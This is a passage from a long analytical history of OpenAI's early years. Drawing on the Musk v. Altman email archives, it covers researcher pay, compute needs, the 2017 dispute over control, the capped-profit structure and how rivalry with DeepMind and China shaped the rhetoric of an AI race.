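If Sutskever was right, the contest was mainly about hiring. Two days later Brockman asked Musk for guidance on pay. The founding team's salaries had risen by $100,000 after the launch to $275,000, plus a small stake in Y Combinator. In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman also listed what other companies were paying or offering the people OpenAI had hired or wanted.

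| Researcher | Company | Yearly pay or offer |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 plus $600,000 in shares |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in shares |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | about $1.25 million, a verbal offer |

Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, though Brockman doubted that anyone good was accepting. He wanted to know whether OpenAI should hold firm if Tulloch asked for more, and whether it should match Google if Google fought to keep Goodfellow.

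In the email where he complained of "extreme mental stress", Musk told Brockman to offer more, because without the best people in the world OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". But DeepMind's offer was the lowest on Brockman's list, and less than OpenAI was already paying its founding team. The high offers came from Facebook and other parts of Google. So ordinary commercial competition had pushed up researchers' pay, and Musk was willing to pay that much because he feared DeepMind.

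Three days after Musk's reply, Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files. The total, $60 million, was considerably more than Musk eventually gave OpenAI.

### A discount from Microsoft

In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms for a three-year deal with Microsoft. OpenAI would pay $10 million for computing with a list price of $60 million. Musk had helped get the discount by phoning Nadella, according to PC Gamer. In return, OpenAI would try out Microsoft's AI software and "evangelize" its cloud service to other researchers, and Altman would appear with Nadella at a Microsoft conference.

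Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Altman said he had felt the same. Within four days Microsoft had dropped the promotion and agreed that either side could leave at any time. Musk accepted, provided Microsoft didn't use the deal in its "active messaging". The discount was probably worth $50 million, though The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) describes the result as a payment of that amount.

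Despite the cheap computing, Musk was soon worried again. AIChief quotes an email from around the end of 2016 in which he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up.

### Sutskever's argument about hardware

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about the importance of computers. In an update for Musk, he explained that a laboratory can use extra machines either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. He thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until recently a large cluster had been useful only for running many experiments, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the computation in training neural networks, on a single experiment. As a result,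 the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

A month later he turned this into a general argument. He said that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, and he attributed this to human psychology. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were thinking, and if it takes less time, they try a bigger model. So the speed of the hardware determines how large a model researchers can usefully study, and therefore which breakthroughs are possible. He compared AI with particle physics, where cleverness can't make up for an accelerator that is too small.

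The argument is more convincing on why slow computers might block progress than on why fast ones would be enough. Sutskever admitted that several key ideas were still missing, and relied on history to show that researchers would find them once they had the machines. He was far too optimistic about the pace. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and thought that in as little as four, an overnight experiment might have a real chance of producing AGI. But he recognized early that hardware would matter much more than most people expected.

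He then compared OpenAI's 600 GPUs with what other laboratories had. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind gave each researcher 50 for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go. These were an outsider's estimates, and part of his account was plainly hearsay, such as a report that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's share of Google's machines. If that report was true, DeepMind, the rival that worried Musk most, was also short of compute.

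Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs. OpenAI expected to employ 80 people by January 2018, so this would have given it about 60 GPUs per person, slightly more than DeepMind's allowance per person. He thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

Most of the $10 billion figure reflected his view of what AGI required. His request implies a price of about $2,700 per GPU, so matching Google Brain's 100,000 GPUs would have cost only roughly $270 million. A laboratory with no rivals might have reached the same figure, but it could have spent the money over a longer period.

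The rest of the plan was more clearly competitive. Sutskever wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and thought that exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up, would put OpenAI far ahead. OpenAI's founders had described it in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, a role that didn't require an overwhelming advantage.

### The dispute over control

On 11 August 2017 an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step. Since July he, Brockman and Sutskever had been discussing a for-profit company, because they doubted that donors would give billions. Musk had also cited a news story about China as a reason to change course.

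Musk wanted to own more than half of the shares and be chief executive. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. With 16 members, his four appointees would hold a quarter of the votes.

That promise was weaker than it sounded. Under his rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment, and Musk would have four. His control would fade only if his own appointees let the board grow. He might well have allowed that, since he expected each major new investor to want a seat.

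OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that when the founders discussed succession, he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI wrote this account during the lawsuit, so it is less reliable than the emails, which are enough on their own to show how much control he wanted.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what success would mean for the world. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they told Musk it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They pointed out that Musk said he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge.

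They had doubts about Altman too. They could not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years influence their decisions.

Musk replied within ten minutes that this was the final straw. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever firmly committed to staying, and that otherwise they could start something on their own. Altman said he was still enthusiastic about a nonprofit. But he privately told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that he had lost a lot of trust in the two men and needed ten days to think.

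The email is good evidence that the two men who wrote it meant what they said about concentrated power. They applied the argument against Hassabis to their own largest donor and lost his funding. The principle also served their interests, since they stood to have more say in a company that Musk didn't control. But they had been willing to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, which is more than most people seeking power would offer.

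### How much money did OpenAI need?

Staying a nonprofit left OpenAI short of money, though perhaps not immediately. Zilis said Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, was unhappy about the for-profit plan. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, had hinted at giving more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned $100 million.

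In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private journal that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He wasn't trying to persuade anyone there, so the journal is probably a better guide to OpenAI's needs for 2018 than anything said in the negotiations. The founders wanted billions for later years, when they expected experiments to become much larger.

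Musk told them that the $10 billion figure would scare off donors. He also complained that he had supplied 70% of the money so far. Other donors later gave much more. OpenAI said in March 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

### "A path of certain failure"

After the September quarrel, Musk argued that OpenAI should merge into Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever did not want to work there and looked for other ways to raise money. One was an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public, which they hoped would bring in $10 billion. OpenAI says Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018. Some of OpenAI's safety staff objected, and by the end of the month Musk opposed it too, because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

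On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla and had worked at OpenAI, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's founders and told them they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers, so the count was a poor measure of its progress. He preferred to count major demonstrations of working systems. He thought there had been two in five years, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, which put the two labs level.

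Karpathy made a better argument in a second email. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and he guessed that it now spent around $500 million a year. DeepMind's accounts for 2017 suggest his guess was close. Alphabet could easily afford this, but OpenAI could not compete on that scale. As long as OpenAI published its work, Google could also copy any advance and run it on far more machines. Karpathy concluded that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free". DeepMind had already used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated characters to run and jump over obstacles, as Sutskever had told Musk the previous July.

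Karpathy proposed using Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow". Musk agreed that only Tesla could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", although he thought its chances were small. Both men worked for Tesla and would benefit if it got OpenAI's researchers. Tesla had also never made an annual profit, and Karpathy's plan depended on the company selling fully self-driving cars within two or three years.

Zilis suggested a different approach on 16 February. According to PC Gamer, she told Musk there was little chance of a good future unless somebody slowed Hassabis down, and urged him to try. Musk doubted he could do so in a meaningful way. Neither seems to have considered that Hassabis might agree to slow down if OpenAI did too.

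At a farewell meeting on 20 February, Musk told OpenAI's staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. OpenAI publicly attributed his departure from the board to a possible conflict of interest with Tesla, which was true but left out the quarrel. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who attended the meeting, testified in 2026 that Musk worried about DeepMind reaching AGI first and "sounded like he wanted to race". Achiam thought this was unsafe and challenged him. Lopatto reported from the trial that Achiam owned millions of dollars in OpenAI shares, which gave him an interest in Musk losing. But his account matches what Musk had been writing for two years.

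In his best-known assessment of OpenAI, on 26 December 2018, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, its probability of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He also wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI removed from the copy it published. The trial exhibit quoted by PC Gamer shows that the name was "Demis". Musk attached an article about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess.

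Musk's 0% estimate applied only if OpenAI didn't get the billions he said it needed, and OpenAI soon raised that money. OpenAI often cites the estimate as a failed prediction, but Musk was much more clearly wrong to assume that only Tesla could provide the money.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could own stakes in it, but their returns were capped. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

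The cap on investors' returns was very high. A year earlier, Altman had been discussing a cap of 50 times their investment with four or five large companies, which Zilis thought were interested mainly in access to OpenAI's technology. The cap would make little difference until OpenAI became enormously valuable, and until then investors could treat the company much like any other. The nonprofit's control was the stronger safeguard, provided its board could resist the people supplying the money.

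OpenAI said it expected to need "many billions of dollars" and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. It blamed the exponential growth of spending on compute across the field. That explanation was accurate but incomplete, because the emails show that its founders had also wanted a lead in hardware. Musk's only comment on the announcement was to ask OpenAI to say explicitly that he had no financial interest in the new company. Microsoft invested a few months later.

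After the change, OpenAI still measured its budget against DeepMind's. In October 2020 Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", according to Internal Tech Emails. Musk had used almost the same words about Tesla.

### Signs that OpenAI was not simply racing

In his January 2018 reply to Musk, Brockman also warned against racing. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that living under communism would be better than dying in a nuclear war. He thought OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race.

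In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this would put OpenAI's enmity toward DeepMind below 1, the level at which a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. But teams in that model cut corners even at much lower levels, so a sincere belief that disaster is worse than defeat does not prevent a race. The same email proposed custom hardware, a massive data centre and growth from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

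OpenAI made a more specific promise in its Charter of April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Typically, this might happen when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week before publication, and Musk, who had left the board by then, thought it sounded fine.

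A promise like this could make a race safer if the leader believed it, because a leader that expects the follower to drop out near the end has less reason to rush. But OpenAI would decide which projects counted as value-aligned, and seven months earlier two of its founders had written that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. DeepMind had little reason to assume it would qualify. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, so OpenAI would spend years trying to keep up before its promise to stop competing applied.

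Even so, it was more than public relations. An OpenAI executive made Hassabis a similar offer privately, over dinner around 2019.

The two laboratories had also worked together on safety. In June 2017, the month Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the laboratories published a joint paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Its authors included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei from OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg from DeepMind. The researchers wanted to train a program to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define in code.

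In their method, a person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network learns to give each clip a score, r, that predicts these choices. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where e is about 2.718. The program then practises getting high scores while the person keeps comparing new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

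The paper shows that researchers on both sides cooperated despite the distrust between their leaders. It is weaker evidence that the laboratories were not competing, because neither gave up a lead by working on it. The method came from a joint safety project, but OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT, the product that left Google trying to catch up.

Hoffman had given money to OpenAI and later pledged some to Hassabis. He also tried to arrange a dinner for Hassabis and Altman around an AI safety conference in California in 2017, according to Outlook Business' *Book Extract*, which describes a "mini cold war" between the two men.

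### Fear of DeepMind, or ambition?

Nando de Freitas, a former senior DeepMind researcher who had reported directly to Hassabis, called most of what was in the emails about the company "absolute rubbish". In November 2024, The Decoder reported, he wrote that DeepMind's researchers were "simply scientists" trying to do good. He said they had opened their laboratories to these people, "especially Elon, and they abused our openness".

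De Freitas knew DeepMind far better than Musk did, though he was defending former colleagues and by then worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. His denial fits what is known about Hassabis, who spent these years trying to stop Google from controlling AGI alone. But well-meaning scientists could still have ended up with too much power, particularly if their owner overruled them, and Hassabis had in fact hoped for a single project. Even if OpenAI's founders were completely wrong about him, their fear could have started a race.

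The more serious challenge is that the fear was partly an excuse for ambition. This is most convincing in Musk's case. In early 2017, when he supposedly thought DeepMind was pulling ahead, he asked OpenAI to send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. According to OpenAI, Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and another researcher spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy away. Someone who thought DeepMind's victory would be a catastrophe should have been reluctant to take a top researcher from its challenger. Musk still wanted control of OpenAI in 2025, when he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for it, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

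Brockman was also thinking about money during the 2017 talks, when he wrote in his journal, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" He testified that he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial. The Next Web reads the journal as a sign that OpenAI had commercial ambitions long before its structure changed, which seems right for 2017. But Brockman was probably not driven by greed alone, because in the same journal he admitted that he wanted Musk out and also wrote that taking the nonprofit from him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

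One undated document combines the two motives, the desire to beat Hassabis and the appeal of winning. It mentions "race dynamics vs Demis + brain", the need to "get there first" and the thought that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad". "Brain" is much more likely to mean Google Brain than neural chips, which was PC Gamer's guess. PC Gamer also attributes the document to Altman, but this is uncertain because the text reads like somebody's notes of a conversation.

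Ambition and distrust are hard to separate because someone who badly wants to build AGI himself will easily find reasons why a rival shouldn't. But the desire to get rich explains OpenAI's first two years poorly. Zaremba had turned down about $1.25 million a year to join, and in February 2016 Musk was already writing about DeepMind winning, well over a year before the founders started bargaining over shares. Money explains the quarrel of 2017 much better, because by then the founders had a company to divide.

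## 2016 to 2026: China and Russia enter the argument

On 21 July 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that China's plans for AI might be a reason to change course. This gave OpenAI's founders another argument for becoming a company, besides the cost of computers and their fear of Hassabis. It is the earliest published message in which any of the founders cites a foreign country as a reason to act, and it came nineteen months after OpenAI was founded and almost seven years after DeepMind was.

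### AlphaGo in Seoul and Wuzhen

DeepMind did much to interest governments in AI. In March 2016 its Go program, AlphaGo, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in Wuzhen, in eastern China. Go originated in China, and the authorities there stopped broadcasters from showing Ke's defeat live.

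On 20 July 2017, less than eight weeks after Ke's last game, the Chinese government published a national plan for AI. Officials could hardly have drafted it in that time, so Ke's defeat probably had little to do with it. The match in Seoul, sixteen months before the plan, is a more plausible influence. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who had once run Google's business in China, linked the plan to Ke's defeat in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Lee had invested in Chinese AI companies, which benefited from a story of national awakening.

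Under the plan, China would keep level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to OpenAI's later summary, the government wanted AI for agriculture, manufacturing, homeland security and surveillance. A country could do all of this without AGI, and the plan did not include a goal of building AGI before DeepMind did. It was still a serious challenge to American companies and perhaps to the American armed forces.

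Google does not seem to have seen China as an opponent in 2017. It had organised the Wuzhen match with the Chinese Go Association while it hoped to rebuild its business in China, which blocked its search engine. In December, five months after the plan came out, it announced an AI research centre in Beijing. Google would probably not have hired a team of researchers there if it had believed it was racing the Chinese state to AGI.

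### "Another reason to change course"

Musk sent his email at 3:34 a.m. with a link to a New York Times article about the plan. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, calling this "maybe another reason to change course".

He assumed that OpenAI would develop something worth stealing and that China would try to steal it. This fear of theft is different from a fear that China would get there first. Someone who fears theft has good reason to guard his work, and perhaps to stop publishing it, but less reason to hurry, although a thief who stays close behind makes any lead less useful.

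The word "another" matters too, because the founders were already changing course. After meeting Musk on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 20 July, the day before the email, Sutskever's regular update listed "Designing the for-profit structure" as an upcoming task. China therefore can't have given the founders the idea of a company. At most, it made them more confident about a decision they were already close to making.

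Brockman replied that he agreed completely, and outlined three steps. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018. The third step was a "Government project (when: ??)". The next few lines are redacted. OpenAI published all three steps in December 2024, but its summary of the exchange mentions only the for-profit step, the one that helped its case against Musk.

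It isn't clear what Brockman meant by a government project. He may have expected the state to take over AGI research once it became powerful enough, or hoped the state would pay for it. Either way, he was thinking about a role for government while OpenAI was still a small nonprofit.

A few weeks later, on 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". In the same talk he said that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, but people rarely quote that part. On 4 September Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3". He also predicted that governments would take AI from companies at gunpoint if they had to. He had expressed much the same fear in his July email.

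Sixteen days later Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman about the danger of an AGI dictatorship. Their letter, among the frankest documents in the collection, discusses Hassabis and Musk as possible dictators and doesn't mention Putin, Xi Jinping or any country. When Musk told the founders the following January that they were on a path of certain failure, he again meant failure relative to Google.

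### Counting the emails

The messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show the same imbalance. Eighteen name Google or DeepMind, one is about China, and none mentions Russia.

| Year | Messages in the collection (approximate) | Naming Google or DeepMind | About China | About Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
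| 2018 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

None of them appear in the few messages from 2019 and 2022. These figures exclude web links, readers' comments below the emails, the "Chinese balls" that OpenAI wanted a robot hand to spin, and the September 2017 letter, which mentions Hassabis but not his company.

Some of the counting choices are debatable. The word "China" appears only in the subject line of Musk's email, which he took from the headline, and counting the two replies in the same thread would bring the total to three. Two of the eighteen messages mention Google only in passing. In August 2017, Zilis noted how much Sutskever could have earned there, and in December 2018, Altman said he was moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. The jump in 2018 is also weak evidence of a growing fear, because five of that year's seven messages belong to one exchange that lasted less than fifteen hours.

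A bigger problem is that the two sides chose which messages to make public. OpenAI released the China thread in a post meant to prove that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. The thread helped because Musk wrote in it about changing course. Nobody had a similar reason to release a message about China that was unrelated to OpenAI's structure. Musk selected documents too, and OpenAI has accused him of cherry-picking from Brockman's journal.

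Redactions could hide remarks about China, as they have hidden at least one about Hassabis. In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a list of possible board members. Every entry is blacked out in OpenAI's copy, but the court's copy shows a note beside one of them. That candidate led the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several technology companies had set up in 2016, and Brockman wrote that Hassabis had originally created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

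In the same email, Brockman said he wanted OpenAI to give governments unbiased advice. He wrote that "we often hear" that governments mistrusted what certain companies told them. This suggests that by early 2018 OpenAI was in touch with people who knew what officials thought, but the collection does not include those conversations.

For these reasons, the ratio of eighteen to one should not be taken literally. The order of events is more reliable. Google appears in Altman's first email about the project, and China appears 26 months later, after the founders had hired a team, fought over salaries, arranged cheap computing from Microsoft and started to design a company. Only an unpublished message from 2015 or 2016 in which the founders discussed China as a rival could reverse that order.

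### Asking governments for money

The fullest account of what OpenAI's leaders told outsiders about China is a 16,000-word New Yorker article by the reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?". It covers how Altman has sold OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as investors (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*).

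In 2017 Altman reportedly told US officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", which would have given the American government a strong reason to fund OpenAI. But the plan China published that year describes an industrial programme, and nobody has publicly shown that China also had a secret crash programme to build AGI.

Altman had used the same comparison in 2015 for the laboratory he was proposing to Musk, and two years later he applied it to a foreign government. He may have believed what he told the officials, since rumours about Chinese projects were easy to find and hard to check. But if he thought China was building AGI as fast as it could, he had good reason to tell Musk, who was worried about China and was still OpenAI's largest donor. Altman doesn't mention it in the messages from that summer and autumn. This is weak evidence, given how the messages were selected,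 but it fits the idea that he raised China mainly to persuade officials.

OpenAI's executives also discussed what became known inside the company as the "countries plan". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other* summarises the New Yorker's findings. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global arms race in AI. Brockman reportedly proposed instead that OpenAI could profit from the rivalry between governments, including those of China and Russia, possibly by getting them to bid against each other.

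Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI. The governments might all prefer that nobody paid, but each would worry that another might pay and leave it without AGI, so they would all end up paying. Clark said this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

A junior researcher who heard the plan in a meeting thought it was completely insane. According to the New Yorker, whose reporters had seen documents from the time, executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said that people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas about frameworks for encouraging countries to cooperate.

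Some of the witnesses have interests of their own. Clark, for example, now works for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Still, OpenAI accepts that its staff discussed how to involve several governments, but disputes what the discussion was for and how serious it was. Documents from the time are better evidence on those points than a company's statement years later. Brockman's "Government project" also shows that he was thinking about some role for the state in July 2017.

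The plan is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reasons for existing. Its founders had said that no single person or company should control AGI, and a bidding war could have given the strongest claim on it to whichever government paid the most. The plan would also have raised money from countries by making them afraid of each other. The employees who objected understood this and deserve credit for stopping the plan. Their success suggests that in those years staff could still block a plan the leadership liked.

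In 2018, while its founders were still bargaining with Alphabet over independence, DeepMind prepared a slide that quoted Putin and Xi. The quotations suited the founders' case, because if presidents believed that AI could decide who would rule the world, it was arguably too important for one company's executives to control. But Alphabet could also have concluded that it should keep something so valuable.

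Leaders at both laboratories brought up foreign states when they wanted something from others. They may have believed the argument, but their aims didn't depend on what Putin or Xi said. Hassabis had wanted DeepMind to be independent since before the sale to Google, and OpenAI had been looking for more money since 2016.

### What governments were doing on their own

American officials had concluded independently of Altman that AI might matter in a contest with China. In November 2014, a year before OpenAI's launch, the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a programme to find new technologies that would preserve America's military lead. His deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomous machines at the centre of it, mainly with China and Russia in mind. In October 2016 the White House pointed out in a research strategy that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers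 published on deep learning.

Chinese interest was also older than the 2017 plan. Baidu, which had bid for Hinton's company in 2012, opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014 and hired Andrew Ng, a well-known American researcher, to lead its AI work. In March 2015 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, asked the Chinese government to support a national AI project called "China Brain" and said he would welcome military involvement. Li made this request more than two months before Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk.

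Li's request is the best evidence for the view that rivalry between states was there from the start. An executive at a leading Chinese company publicly asked for a state programme before OpenAI existed. But the request implies that China did not yet have one. Li also had the same interest in public money that OpenAI's leaders would have two years later. The published emails contain no sign that Altman or Musk noticed the proposal.

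The Pentagon's interest had little influence on the two laboratories either. Many of the people who could build AI did not want to work for American officials. Google had accepted a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology when it bought the company. In 2017 another part of Google took on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees protested in 2018, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

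Governments would probably have come to compete over AI eventually even if DeepMind and OpenAI had never existed. But that competition doesn't explain why the two laboratories began when they did, because neither needed government money or orders to start. AlphaGo's victories may even have helped persuade Chinese officials to act, in which case DeepMind contributed to the competition between states.

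### Does talking about a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about this kind of language. They were partly responding to China's plan and to companies' competition for researchers. They worried mostly that talk of a race could be harmful even if no race was taking place. Such talk encourages people to see each other as threats and makes cooperation look naive, so it can bring about the contest it describes. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this would be an increase in enmity. If a real race followed, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected developers to neglect safety and the risk of conflict between countries to rise. They wanted researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

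Their argument makes the countries plan look worse, because the plan would have used fear between states as a sales technique. The argument is also awkward for people who warn about races, since each warning repeats the idea of a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think silence was the answer, because developers who are actually racing need to know it if they are going to stop.

The number of articles that presented AI as a competition grew after 2012, but their share of all articles about AI fell. *Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period to measure this.

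The number of articles using the language of competition could rise while their share fell because journalists were writing far more about AI of every kind. To take invented numbers, if 30 out of 100 articles use that language in one year and 200 out of 1,000 use it a few years later, the number has grown almost sevenfold while the share has dropped from 30% to 20%. Between 2012 and 2019, coverage of other AI subjects, such as business and jobs, grew even faster than coverage of an AI race. But a reader in 2019 would have come across many more stories about the race than in 2012, and might easily have concluded that it now dominated AI coverage.

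The study is evidence against the idea that China's plan and Putin's remark turned the whole public discussion of AI into one about national rivalry. But it ends before ChatGPT's release and can't show what officials or laboratory leaders believed, and English-language articles are a poor guide to opinion in Beijing.

### After ChatGPT

The argument that a laboratory or country must move fast or China will lead in AI became much more prominent once AI was a large business. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, made a similar case in an open letter to President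 Donald Trump.

The article draws on a research paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and others, so it is not an independent check on that paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also been criticising race rhetoric for years. But the statements the article collects are public, and they show that companies with a lot to lose from regulation said that regulation would help China. It is unclear from the statements how many of the people involved would have thought so even with nothing to lose.

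AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a critical study of the industry, calls the framing "a critical asset for US AI firms". It argues that the framing brings companies support from their own government and potentially from many others that want a chance in the race. The support from other governments sounds a little like a milder, public version of the countries plan, though no company now has to start a bidding war if governments already believe they will fall behind without American AI.

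OpenAI's language changed too. Its 2015 launch announcement and 2018 Charter named no country. In December 2024, in the post that included Musk's email about China, OpenAI wrote that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan, warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", the date in the Chinese plan that Musk had read about in 2017.

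DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had surprised American developers two months earlier with a cheap and capable model, so the warning had some basis. But OpenAI also asked for permission to train its models on copyrighted material and for relief from state AI laws, both of which would have benefited it whether or not China was close behind. The submission is therefore good evidence that OpenAI expected the China argument to work on the Trump administration, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI itself was in a hurry.

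*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hassabis had already used the Manhattan Project comparison for DeepMind, and Altman for OpenAI, but the commission was proposing such a project as national policy. In July 2025 the US administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

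The government did not always act as though it was in such a race. Around the same time, the administration decided to let the American chipmaker Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China, which upset national security experts in Washington. The sales would give China some of the hardware it needed to compete for AGI, so the decision makes more sense if officials also cared about Nvidia's revenue, or thought that China would be easier to manage if it depended on American chips.

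### Is China racing?

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* argued in 2025 that the usual picture was powerful but misleading. On this view, the Chinese government wants AI to serve long-term development, while Silicon Valley is pursuing superintelligence. That fits the 2017 plan's emphasis on farms, factories and security. Rendall and colleagues likewise wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

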